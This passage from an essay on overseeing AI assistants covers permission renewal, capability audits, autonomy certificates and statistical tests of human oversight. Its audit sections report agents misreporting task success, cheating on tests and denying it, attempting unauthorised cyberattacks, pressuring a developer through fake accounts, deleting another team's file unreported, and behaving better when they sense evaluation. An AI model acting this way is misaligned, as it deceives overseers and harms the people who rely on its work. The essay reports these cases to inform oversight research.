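That was reasonable for a registry with minimal risk, and many patients might agree. *Adolescent Assent and Reconsent for Biobanking* cites a survey of 211 adolescents in British Columbia in which 55% called re-consent important, but 54% would let researchers keep using samples if they couldn't get an answer. The argument is weaker for an assistant that may pay another fraudster tomorrow. The manager is also much easier to reach than a former patient, because she uses the assistant every day.

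### Choices that people can change at any time

"Dynamic consent" gives participants a web page where they can review and change their choices at any time, along with regular news about the research. The CHRIS health study in northern Italy has used it since 2011. *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study* (Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues, 2022) reports that 22 of the study's 13,393 participants changed a choice between 2011 and 2018. Half the changes came within about 18 days of the original consent.

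Participants told the researchers that they valued being able to change their minds, and most may have been content with their choices. But the figure would be the same if people had forgotten the page existed. Mascalzoni and colleagues, who run the study, reject the criticism that dynamic consent tires people with repeated requests. Their experience doesn't really test that criticism, because a choice in CHRIS stays in force until the participant changes it. An assistant's settings page works the same way, and the manager could easily go years without opening it.

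The CHRIS study offers some support for letting people narrow a permission. Participants can refuse to share their data with outside researchers and stay in the study. Mascalzoni and colleagues think that without this option some people would have left or never joined.

People disagree about how often they want to be asked for consent. Among 1,510 respondents in *Attitudes of Longitudinal Study Participants and Members of the Public*, 39% preferred to consent once to all future data sharing, and 41.7% wanted a chance to refuse each time. Institutions find repeated requests hard to carry out. In *Re-consent practices in biobanks in Japan*, about 70% of the people involved with biobanks considered re-consent necessary, but only 25% of the biobanks did it. One reason is cost, which Cote and colleagues estimated at $47.60 for each person they tried to reach, though a consent page inside an AI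 assistant would cost far less.

### The 90-day rule in UK open banking

Open banking lets customers give other companies, such as budgeting app makers, access to their bank account data. Under the original UK rule, customers had to prove their identity to the bank again every 90 days, or the app lost access. Finextra's *FCA’s amendment to the 90 day PSD2 rule comes into effect* explains that they had to provide two security credentials each time, for every app and every bank.

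According to Finextra's *FCA boosts Open Banking by removing 3-month re-authentication requirement*, a trade association told the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator, that companies were losing around 20–40% of customers at the 90-day re-authentication deadline. If the same share left at each deadline, a company would keep between 13% and 41% of its customers after a year. Actual losses over the year were probably smaller, because people who have renewed once are more likely to renew again.

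The figure comes from an industry that wanted the rule changed. It also doesn't distinguish people who gave up on the process from people who no longer wanted the app, for whom the rule worked as intended.

In November 2021 the FCA announced that customers would no longer have to go back to the bank, and would instead reconfirm their consent with the company that uses the data (OBIE, *FCA publishes changes to 90-day reauthentication rules*, 2021). They now choose "yes" or "no" every 90 days. FCA's *PS21/19* (2021) presents the change as a way to remove barriers to growth, innovation and competition. Duncan (2021), in *FCA 90-day rule change ‘huge win’ for Open Banking industry*, quotes feedback that called the old requirement "onerous". Credit Connect's *FCA outlines new open finance measures* quotes a further call from the industry, in 2026, to review the 90-day rule because it increases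 drop-off.

The FCA was right to separate two questions that the old rule had combined, whether this is really the customer and whether the customer still wants the service. Only the second is re-consent, and it doesn't require a password. But under the new rule, the company that asks it gains from a "yes". An assistant's developer would have the same incentive to make "renew everything" the largest button on the page. The joinery would do better to have its bank, rather than the developer, ask about payments.

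### Permissions that expire from disuse

Since Android 11, Google's phone software has automatically reset an app's permissions if nobody uses the app for a few months, and in December 2021 Google began extending this to billions more devices, according to the Android Developers Blog (2021). An earlier post on the Android Developers Blog (2021) reported resets for 8.5 million apps in 14 days.

Automatic expiry helps because people lose track of what they have allowed. In *I do (not) need that Feature!*, Prange, Knierim and colleagues (2024) studied 132 Android users, who averaged 99 apps each. When asked about permissions that were switched on, users correctly said they were on 49% of the time, wrongly said they were off 21% of the time, and didn't know the rest of the time. In *Stuck in the Permissions With You* (2023), 57.9% of the users surveyed had no idea how to remove a permission.

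Removing an unused permission also causes people very little inconvenience. Google's Chrome browser now withdraws notification permission from websites that send many notifications and get little response. It tells the user, who can restore the permission or turn the feature off. Agarwal reports in *Reducing notification overload for a quieter browsing experience in Chrome* that total notification clicks barely changed in tests.

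Disuse is a poor test for an assistant as a whole, because the joinery's assistant runs every day. It works better for single permissions. The assistant has never opened the personnel folder, so that access could end without bothering the manager. But the test would miss payments to new accounts, the permission that most needed a decision, because she had used it recently.

Prange and colleagues also found that when people change an app's permissions, they change about four at a time. This suggests that one page listing all of an assistant's permissions would suit people better than separate questions spread over the year.

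### Proposals for agents

Most services that let software act in a person's account use a standard called OAuth. The software receives a digital pass, or token, that states what it may do. Tokens often expire within hours, but this doesn't ensure re-consent because the software can usually obtain a new one without asking anybody. Bucci and colleagues therefore want standards to treat how long a credential such as a token lasts separately from how long its "mission", the job it was issued for, lasts.

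*Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a user called Alice. On Monday she asks her assistant to plan a picnic. On Tuesday it requests permission to book a park, but by then the request has lost its connection to the picnic and could look like a scam. If Alice changes her mind, she should be able to cancel the picnic and every permission the assistant holds for it. OAuth has no standard way to do this, because its revocation procedure handles one token at a time.

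The work is at an early stage:

- Chen and colleagues' document is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It lists gaps without proposing solutions, and it expires on 13 February 2027 unless someone updates it.
- AAuth, a draft protocol by Dick Hardt, makes the mission a formal object that software can refer to. Bucci and colleagues call this a significant step, but say that AAuth can't yet ensure that an agent passes on only part of its authority when it delegates to another agent.
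- Transaction tokens tie an authorisation to one specific transaction. An approval for the timber merchant's old account would then not cover a payment to a new one.
- Bucci and colleagues' own document is an editor's draft. It sets out requirements and leaves the design to others.

Bucci and colleagues focus on whether the person can still stand behind the agent's actions, and explicitly leave the agent's reliability to future work. Their requirements would help if the manager fell ill, but wouldn't trigger a renewal if the developer replaced the model.

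Legislation is no further along. The UK government's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), published in July, asks whether the rules on consent, authentication and liability need to change for payments made by AI agents. The government has already committed to letting the FCA write new authentication rules.

### Is the user free to refuse?

The manager could start approving renewals without reading them. She would see a renewal request four times a year rather than 240 times a morning, so habituation should be slower. But she may also have to renew permissions for a banking app, an accounting package and a dozen other services, and habituation depends on the total number of requests. This is a reason to require full renewals only where the possible harm is serious, and to let unused permissions expire without prompting her.

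The manager may also be unable to say no, which is a harder problem. If the joinery has cut her hours because the assistant handles the invoices, ending its authority would leave suppliers unpaid. The option to narrow that authority helps because she can withdraw only the riskiest permission. The monthly morning of unaided work proposed earlier also helps by keeping a manual alternative available. Even a willing "yes" isn't strong evidence that the arrangement is good for her, since users gave above-average ratings to some conversations that could disempower them.

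The person who renews access may also not be the one who bears the risk. At the joinery, the owner could renew the assistant's access to the personnel folder, and the other employees would never know. Chen and colleagues use the term "data subject" for someone the data describes who takes no part in the authorisation, which includes every customer who emails the joinery. Asking each customer for consent would be unworkable, but the firm could tell them what the assistant reads and give them somebody to complain to. Employees could have a say in permissions that concern them directly.

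Another safeguard is to ask for consent again when the decision passes to someone else. The hospital did this with the former child patients, whose parents had consented for them. Likewise, if the joinery hires a new office manager, the permissions her predecessor granted should lapse, because she will have to oversee the assistant.

### Signs that renewal isn't working

As with approval rates, a high renewal rate alone proves little. The clearest warning would be nearly everyone renewing everything within seconds. A 300-word page takes about 75 seconds to read at an ordinary pace, so if the typical user renews in six seconds, most users haven't read it.

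A better test is whether bad news changes how many users renew. If 98% renew in full after a quarter without incidents, and 97% do so after a quarter in which the assistant lost money, the summary is having almost no effect on their decisions. A company could also ask users a week later which permissions they had renewed. If they do no better than the phone users did, they learned little from the renewal.

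Other figures would show that renewal is too demanding. If most lapsed permissions are renewed within a day, the deadline is mainly affecting people who forgot to renew. If staff start giving the assistant their own passwords to avoid the process, the firm has lost track of what the assistant can do.

The joinery could measure its dependence on the assistant by switching it off for a day before each renewal. If the manager can still get the urgent bills paid, she is free to end the assistant's authority, but otherwise she will have to renew it regardless of what is on the page.

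## Capability audits after deployment

The renewal page gave the office manager a record of the assistant's work since September. The record didn't show what the new model might do if a fraudster sent a better forgery, or whether she would still notice the model's mistakes, so somebody has to test for both.

A capability audit repeatedly tests what a deployed assistant can do and compares the results with the authority it holds and with what its overseers can check. These audits have no standard form for AI assistants, so the five-step version described here is an illustration. Developers, researchers and government bodies already do some of the steps separately.

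### Why one test before release isn't enough

Developers test a model before they release it. But the joinery's assistant consists of a model, tools, stored notes and instructions, any of which can change afterwards.

A new model can be more capable than the last one and still behave worse in some respects. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in simulated security exercises more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such attacks, so the result reflects what the model attempts rather than what a customer would see.

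Memory can change how an assistant behaves without any update. Suppose the joinery's assistant read the forged email and saved a note that the timber merchant's new account was "confirmed". The next month it would rely on that note, and nobody would recheck the email. The 2026 Singapore Consensus warns that an agent which keeps information between sessions may stop behaving as it did when it was approved. It recommends monitoring this drift with software that runs independently of the agent. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses the term "mis-evolution" for the risk that agents go wrong as they expand their own memory and tools.

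People give an assistant longer jobs as they come to trust it. A test on 20-step tasks may be a poor predictor of how well it does 200-step tasks a year later.

Some behaviour is too rare to find before deployment. OpenAI predicts how a model will behave by simulating its release on about 1.3 million conversations. According to *The perilous state of frontier AI* (2026), this method can't measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A model that did something harmful once in 500,000 messages would do it 200 times a day on a service that handled 100 million messages a day.

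### An audit in five steps

The auditor starts by listing everything the assistant has permission to do. At the joinery, the list should come from the bank, the email provider and the file system, because the assistant's settings page may leave out access that somebody granted elsewhere.

The next step is to test how reliably the assistant does its real tasks. The auditor could have it process 200 of last year's invoices in a copy of the firm's systems, then compare the results with what the firm should have paid. The assistant's own summary isn't good enough for this. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misreporting of success in about 2% of them. One agent announced that it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted a test it couldn't convert. Asking the agent may not help either. *Every frontier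 AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked.

The auditor then tests whether the assistant can do things that nobody authorised, such as reset a password, find the contents of the personnel folder through a search, or pay through the supplier's website if the bank refuses a payment. Ordinary work may never reveal these abilities because it doesn't require them.

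These tests need a properly sealed copy of the firm's systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected. A nine-person joinery shouldn't attempt this step alone, so it would depend on the developer or an outside tester.

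The fourth step is to test the manager who oversees the assistant, since her skill at spotting mistakes may have faded. She checks a batch of the assistant's work in which the auditor already knows the mistakes. The batch should include mistakes that the new model makes, because they may be harder to spot than the old model's.

Suppose the old model gets 20 invoices in 1,000 wrong and the manager catches 12 of them, so eight get through. The new model gets 12 wrong, but its mistakes look more plausible, so she catches only three and nine get through. The developer could truthfully advertise a 40% cut in errors, yet the joinery would be slightly worse off.

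Finally, the firm decides whether to widen, keep or cut each permission. It should widen one only if the assistant did the task reliably and the manager either caught most of the remaining mistakes or could reverse them. It should cut one if the assistant's mistakes have become too hard for the manager to recognise, or if the tests found a way around a limit. The firm records the results on the next renewal page. It should run another audit whenever it adopts a new model or tool, or plans to give the assistant more authority.

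### Why average scores mislead

If each step succeeds or fails independently and one failure spoils the job, an assistant that gets 99% of steps right has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of completing a 100-step job. To complete 90% of such jobs, it would need to get about 99.9% of steps right.

The steps in a real job aren't independent, so more jobs can come out right than a calculation assuming independence would predict. Suppose an assistant does 100 jobs of 100 steps each and makes 100 mistakes in total. If the mistakes fall at random, about 37 jobs will have none, but if they all fall in the same ten jobs, 90 will have none. The assistant may also notice and repair some of its mistakes. Because the score per step is 99% in all these cases, an auditor has to run whole jobs and count how many come out right.

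A single run can mislead too, because its score doesn't show whether the assistant makes the same mistakes every time. Suppose the assistant reads 97% of the joinery's invoices correctly on one run. If it always fails on the same invoices, it will read 97% of them correctly on all of five runs. If its mistakes fall at random, it will read only about 86% (0.97⁵) correctly all five times. The manager can learn which invoices to check if the mistakes repeat, but if they are random, any invoice could be wrong.

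Many of the joinery's invoices are scans, so the assistant might read one copy correctly and misread a slightly different one. An auditor could give it several versions of each invoice, with the page tilted or the supplier's name abbreviated, and count an invoice as correct only if the assistant reads every version correctly.

### Earning autonomy

The 2026 Singapore Consensus recommends "graduated autonomy", in which people relax approval requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability. Developers would use records of the agent's performance to decide when it needs fewer approvals. The organisation using the agent would choose the kind of oversight for each action based on its risk, reversibility and complexity.

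The Consensus doesn't specify how long a good record has to be, who should verify it or when the extra autonomy should end. It acknowledges that governance lags behind the way people grant and adjust autonomy.

The length of the record matters when the joinery's manager decides whether to stop approving the assistant's payments. In the 90-day term that began in September, the assistant has made 140 payments to accounts on file without a problem. An assistant that got one payment in 100 wrong would still have about a one in four chance of making 140 good ones. At a 95% confidence level, the record rules out only error rates above about 2.1%.

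Prompting the manager to check a €50 payment isn't worth the time it takes. Even if the assistant got 2.1% of payments wrong and the manager caught 60% of those errors, a prompt would prevent about €0.64 of losses and use €0.67 of the manager's time. For an €8,400 payment, the prompt is worth its cost unless the error rate is below about one in 7,560. Ruling out a higher rate would take about 22,600 payments without a mistake. At the joinery's pace of 140 payments every 90 days, that is about 40 years, longer than any assistant will keep the same model.

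A developer could collect enough records much sooner by pooling those of thousands of customers, but other firms may have different suppliers and attract different fraudsters. The record also has to include payments that the assistant requested and the manager refused, because otherwise the assistant gets credit for the manager's work.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose a more formal arrangement. They define five levels of autonomy by the user's role:

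1. As an operator, the user makes the plans and the agent helps on request.
2. As a collaborator, the user shares the planning and the work with the agent.
3. As a consultant, the user gives advice and preferences while the agent takes the lead.
4. As an approver, the user steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs permission.
5. As an observer, the user can watch the agent and switch it off, but not direct it.

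Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design choice separate from its capability. A very capable agent can still operate at a low level of autonomy if its designers make it consult the user before each action.

An autonomy certificate would set the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, instructions, tools and setting. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent won't exceed a particular level. An outside body, such as AISI, METR or a private company, would then run its own private tests before issuing the certificate.

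The certificate has no fixed expiry date, but it becomes invalid when the agent's specifications or setting change. The developer then has to apply again, with a faster review for minor updates. This works well when the agent gets a new browser tool. But the specifications that Feng and colleagues list don't include stored memory, so nine months of notes might not trigger a renewal, and a decline in the overseer's skill certainly wouldn't. A fixed expiry date would require a renewal in both cases.

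Feng and colleagues also outline a test for choosing an agent's level of autonomy. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a standby user helps a little more in each round until it succeeds, and the amount of help determines the level. An agent might need help because its designers made it ask, or because it isn't good enough to continue alone. Feng and colleagues want to measure autonomy independently of capability, so the test would have to separate these cases.

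The larger gap for oversight is that a certificate covers the agent and not the person. At level 4, the joinery would know that its assistant asks before paying, but not whether the manager reads the request. Feng and colleagues list meaningless rubber-stamping as an open question at that level.

### Repeated testing in public

Outside testers already publish results for many models. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how models perform on 17 safety benchmarks. Gray Swan tests new releases as they appear and keeps the test items private so they don't end up in training data.

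*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The benchmark uses 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

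| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceX) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The tracker's reports on the two Gemini 4 models are dated six days apart, and one model cheated more than twice as often as the other. A customer whose assistant switched between them would probably see no difference on the settings page. A small firm could learn from a public tracker that such a switch deserves a closer look.

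The scores can also mislead because they are averages over the scenarios. An agent that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%. A firm that used it mainly for that kind of task would see cheating in far more than 0.8% of runs. Gray Swan also tests models in its own environments, without the joinery's tools, notes or suppliers.

### Safe because it isn't capable enough

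An audit can conclude that an assistant is safe because it behaves well, because other safeguards would stop it from causing harm, or because it can't do much damage. The last reason is the most likely to stop being true as assistants become more capable.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assessed the risk that the company's models would cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developer didn't intend. Anthropic rated this risk as low for its models as of July. It first argued that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, or skill at doing harmful things unnoticed.

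METR staff reviewed that argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

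Such a verdict applies only to the models it covers. At the joinery, the manager might let the assistant keep working in the inbox because it can't get through the bank's login checks by itself. A later model might be able to, and her reason would no longer hold even though she had changed nothing. By METR's measure, the length of task that models can finish has been doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. Models' skill at hiding things may grow faster or slower, but nobody should assume it stays the same.

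Anthropic's earlier assessments had also relied on what its models couldn't do. METR (2025) agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 was low, partly because of that model's limited capabilities. Early in 2026, Anthropic assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still judged the catastrophic risk from July's models to be low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

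An assurance of this kind should therefore state which models it covers, for what period, and which test result would invalidate it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside four developers, gives its assessment window as 16 February to 16 March. Auditors also need harder tests ready before a model reaches the top score on the old ones, or they will have to rely on opinion.

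### Behaviour in tests and behaviour at work

A model may behave better in an audit because it recognises that it is being tested. During an AISI evaluation, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason, which could be improved training or the models' awareness of the evaluation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists among its limitations the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes.

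Records of real work, like the coding sessions that Zhang studied, largely avoid this problem because nobody staged them. But they cover only situations that have already come up. An assistant can build a long, honest record on routine invoices and use it to earn autonomy in conditions where nobody has tested it.

Working alongside other agents is one condition that can change how a model behaves. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone mostly cheated after they saw a teammate do it. When the record showed that the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated. The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier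 seen an empty record.

The joinery's assistant might have a spotless record and then start dealing with suppliers' assistants. That change of setting would end its certificate under Feng and colleagues' proposal, but under graduated autonomy the firm itself would have to realise that the old record no longer applied.

### Auditors who need the firm's permission

An outside auditor needs access to the model, the logs and the staff, and the company being audited usually controls all of them. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues didn't change their conclusions. But they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they depended on what the company had chosen to write down.

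METR had much wider access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify people with such ties. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw.

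These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but an auditor without formal power can still help uncover problems. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems, and found three. While gathering files for METR, it discovered a set of transcripts the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

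The joinery has no such auditor and will mostly depend on tests by the developer that sells it the assistant. It can at least check its own invoices and manager, which the developer can't do without the firm's help. But if the same manager chooses the test invoices, marks the results and decides whether to keep the assistant, she is auditing herself, so the owner or the firm's accountant could choose the invoices instead.

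## Null-hypothesis tests of oversight

If the office manager catches half of the fake invoices in an audit, the joinery still doesn't know how much it depends on her, because the bank might have blocked the same payments anyway. A null-hypothesis test assumes that oversight makes no difference and checks whether the data refute that assumption. Such tests have no standard form for AI assistants, so the joinery's versions and most of the calculations here are illustrations. The methods come from airports, courts, child protection and laboratory experiments.

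### Two assumptions to refute

A null hypothesis is the assumption that the thing under test has no effect. Two are worth testing for an AI assistant:

- The oversight null: removing the overseer would change no outcome.
- The influence null: the assistant leaves people's judgements as they would have been without it.

A firm that relies on an overseer hopes to reject the oversight null. The influence null matters because an overseer can't check an assistant well if it shapes what she thinks.

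A test can produce a false alarm, where a useless overseer looks useful by chance. Researchers usually design tests so that a useless overseer has at most a 5% chance of causing one. A test can also miss the effect of an overseer who helps. Its statistical power is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size, and a larger sample increases that chance.

Suppose the assistant makes 200 small payments and the manager reviews a random half of them. Four of the 100 reviewed payments are wrong, compared with six of the 100 unreviewed ones. This result neither refutes the oversight null nor gives it much support, because the figures are compatible with anything from review preventing eight mistakes per 100 payments to review adding four.

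To show that review makes no difference, the owner needs an equivalence test. He decides in advance what difference is too small to matter, such as one mistake per 100 payments, and checks whether the whole plausible range of differences lies within that margin. Here the range is far too wide. Anyone who wants to drop a review on the grounds that it does nothing should have to pass such a test, as should a developer who claims that its assistant doesn't sway its users.

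### Planted errors

The easiest way to test oversight is to plant errors. The firm's accountant adds fake payment requests to the manager's queue, and the software blocks the payment if the manager approves one.

A test with very few fake requests can show that a reviewer has some ability to tell them from genuine ones. Suppose she refuses 3% of genuine requests. If she couldn't tell the two apart, she would refuse three or more of 14 fakes less than 1% of the time, so refusing three would be good evidence that she can. But three out of 14 is a very poor catch rate, so her firm should aim to show more than that she does better than chance.

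If she catches all 14, the firm can be 95% confident that her catch rate for such errors is above 80%. Someone with a catch rate of exactly 80% would catch all 14 only 4.4% of the time (0.8¹⁴). Each miss increases the number of planted errors the firm needs:

| Misses | Planted errors needed to support a catch rate above 80% | Planted errors needed to support a catch rate above 95% |
|---|---|---|
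| None | 14 | 59 |
| One | 22 | 93 |

The 14-error test has little power. A manager who really catches 90% of errors would catch all 14 only 23% of the time, so she would usually fail to show that she catches more than 80%.

A small firm also can't collect results quickly. If the accountant plants one fake for every 50 payments, planting 14 takes 700 payments, or about 15 months at the joinery's pace, and planting 59 would take more than five years.

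The result applies only to the kinds of people and errors in the test. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that non-experts deferred to an AI's wrong diagnoses, while clinicians were more likely to recognise its mistakes. A developer that tests its payment prompts on students therefore learns little about how bookkeepers would respond to them.

The silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' coding tasks were planted errors too. If we treat each case as independent, 28 fixes out of 71 imply a catch rate between roughly 28% and 51%, which is clearly above zero and below 80%.

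A software fault accidentally created a similar test in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-protection hotline workers receive a risk score from 1 to 20 for each reported family. The software miscalculated some of the scores for more than a year. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores workers saw with those they should have seen.

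The software flags the highest-risk cases for investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to decline one. Workers sent 66% of all flagged cases for investigation, but only 57% of those the software had flagged by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher for investigation, and around 30% of the rest.

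So the workers weren't just following the score, although they still investigated most of the wrongly flagged families. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two reasons for their success. They could look up the original records, which were often correct when the score was wrong. They had also learned the job before the software arrived, so newer staff may not do as well.

### Randomly removing or adding review

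Planted errors show whether an overseer notices a problem, but not whether her refusal changes what happens. A more direct way to test the null hypothesis that oversight makes no difference is to let a random share of real work go ahead without review and compare the results with those of reviewed work.

Testing whether review reduces errors takes a lot of data because real mistakes are rare. If 1% of a joinery's payments are wrong and review would cut that to 0.4%, the joinery would need about 3,000 payments with review and 3,000 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would take more than ten years. It would also be reckless to remove review from large payments for a test. The joinery could instead have its accountant review a random tenth of the payments that nobody currently approves.

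Where a human has to make the final decision, researchers can't remove the human, but they can randomise whether that person sees the AI's advice. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether people under arrest must pay cash bail to go free. The judge saw a computer-generated recommendation in a random half of 1,891 cases.

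The difficulty is that nobody knows what the people who got cash bail would have done if the judge had released them without it. A little algebra gets round this. As shares of all cases,

wrong decisions = 2 × (released and then offended) + (given cash bail) − (would offend if released)

The last term is unknown, but random assignment makes it the same on average with and without the advice. It therefore cancels out when researchers subtract one group's wrong decisions from the other's.

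The advice didn't significantly change the judge's rate of wrong decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated how the algorithm would have done alone, by working out the best and worst results it could have had in cases with unknown outcomes. The algorithm tended to do worse than the judge, mainly because it recommended cash bail for more people who would have caused no trouble. Removing the judge would therefore probably have made decisions less accurate.

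A larger trial is the best evidence that people and an algorithm can do well together. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied 4,681 reports of possible child abuse or neglect in a US county. Teams of social workers decided which families to investigate, and for a random set of families they could also consult the algorithm's risk score. Children in those families later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated the same share of families with and without the score.

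The teams considered more than the score when deciding which families to investigate. Their notes suggest that having the score freed them to discuss things it didn't cover, such as a recent change in a child's circumstances. Letting the algorithm decide alone would have been illegal and impractical, so Grimon and Mills estimated how it would have done and concluded that the teams with the score probably did better. That estimate is weaker evidence than the fall in injuries, which they measured by comparing randomly assigned groups. But the trial involved hundreds of workers, whereas the Dane County experiment covered only one judge.

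### Comparison with simply accepting the answer

An overseer can stop many bad requests and still make more mistakes than someone who approves everything, because she also refuses some good ones. Let e be the share of requests that are wrong, q her catch rate and f the share of good requests she refuses. She makes fewer mistakes than simple deference to the assistant only if

e × q > (1 − e) × f

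If 1% of an assistant's requests are wrong and a reviewer catches 60% of those, she must refuse fewer than about 0.6% of the good ones to make fewer errors than approving everything would. If a better model gets only 0.1% wrong and she still catches 60% of those, the limit falls to 0.06%. As the assistant becomes more accurate, it gets harder for a person to reduce the total number of errors.

Weighting mistakes by their cost can reverse the result. If a missed forgery costs €8,400 and querying a good payment costs €10, the manager could query about half of the good payments and still save the firm money, even with the better model.

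Most research on people working with AI only counts mistakes or scores quality. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

The average conceals a split. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 worse than the AI's own. One set of experiments, which used the same design for different tasks, shows both patterns:

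| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This is worrying for oversight, because assistants outperform people at a growing number of tasks.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell 0.35 standard deviations short of the better of people alone and AI alone. Most of the experiments didn't measure how well the AI did alone, so they could show that AI helps people but not that people improve on the AI. Only 171 of the results could therefore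 contribute to the 0.35 figure.

These averages don't mean that firms should remove their overseers. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI advised and a person decided, whereas an agent's overseer mostly lets it work and occasionally steps in. A firm also doesn't know beforehand whether its staff or its AI will do better on a new task. The agents that compiled the 2026 analysis may also have misread some papers, since the human checks on their work were small.

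Comparing a method with simple deference can also show that it only appears to work. In a 2022 study by Bowman and co-authors, people who could question a chatbot beat both the chatbot and unaided people on hard questions. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias* and found that, on factual questions, people did best when they didn't talk to the chatbot at all, and did worse the longer they talked. They may have answered when they knew the answer and accepted the chatbot's answer when they didn't. That strategy raises the score, but people who use it don't check the answers they can't already judge for themselves.

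Recchia and colleagues then tested a way to help people check AI answers. They hired 106 freelancers to judge answers by GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, to 48 questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Everyone spent about 20 minutes per question researching online. Half also got a list of points to look into, which GPT-4 had written to help them evaluate its answer. The researchers chose the sample size to give a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of about eight percentage points.

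The group with the list got 73% right and the group without it 74%. This null result is more informative than most because the published averages and spreads imply a plausible range for the list's effect, from about three points worse to one point better. The study would pass an equivalence test with a margin of four points, so the list was of little or no use in these conditions.

GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so neither group did better after 20 minutes of research than it would have by accepting every answer. The research made people more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. Several said they had found nothing that contradicted the answer and took this as support for it. The office manager could make the same mistake with a forged email by confirming that the merchant exists and the invoice number is right, neither of which shows who owns the account.

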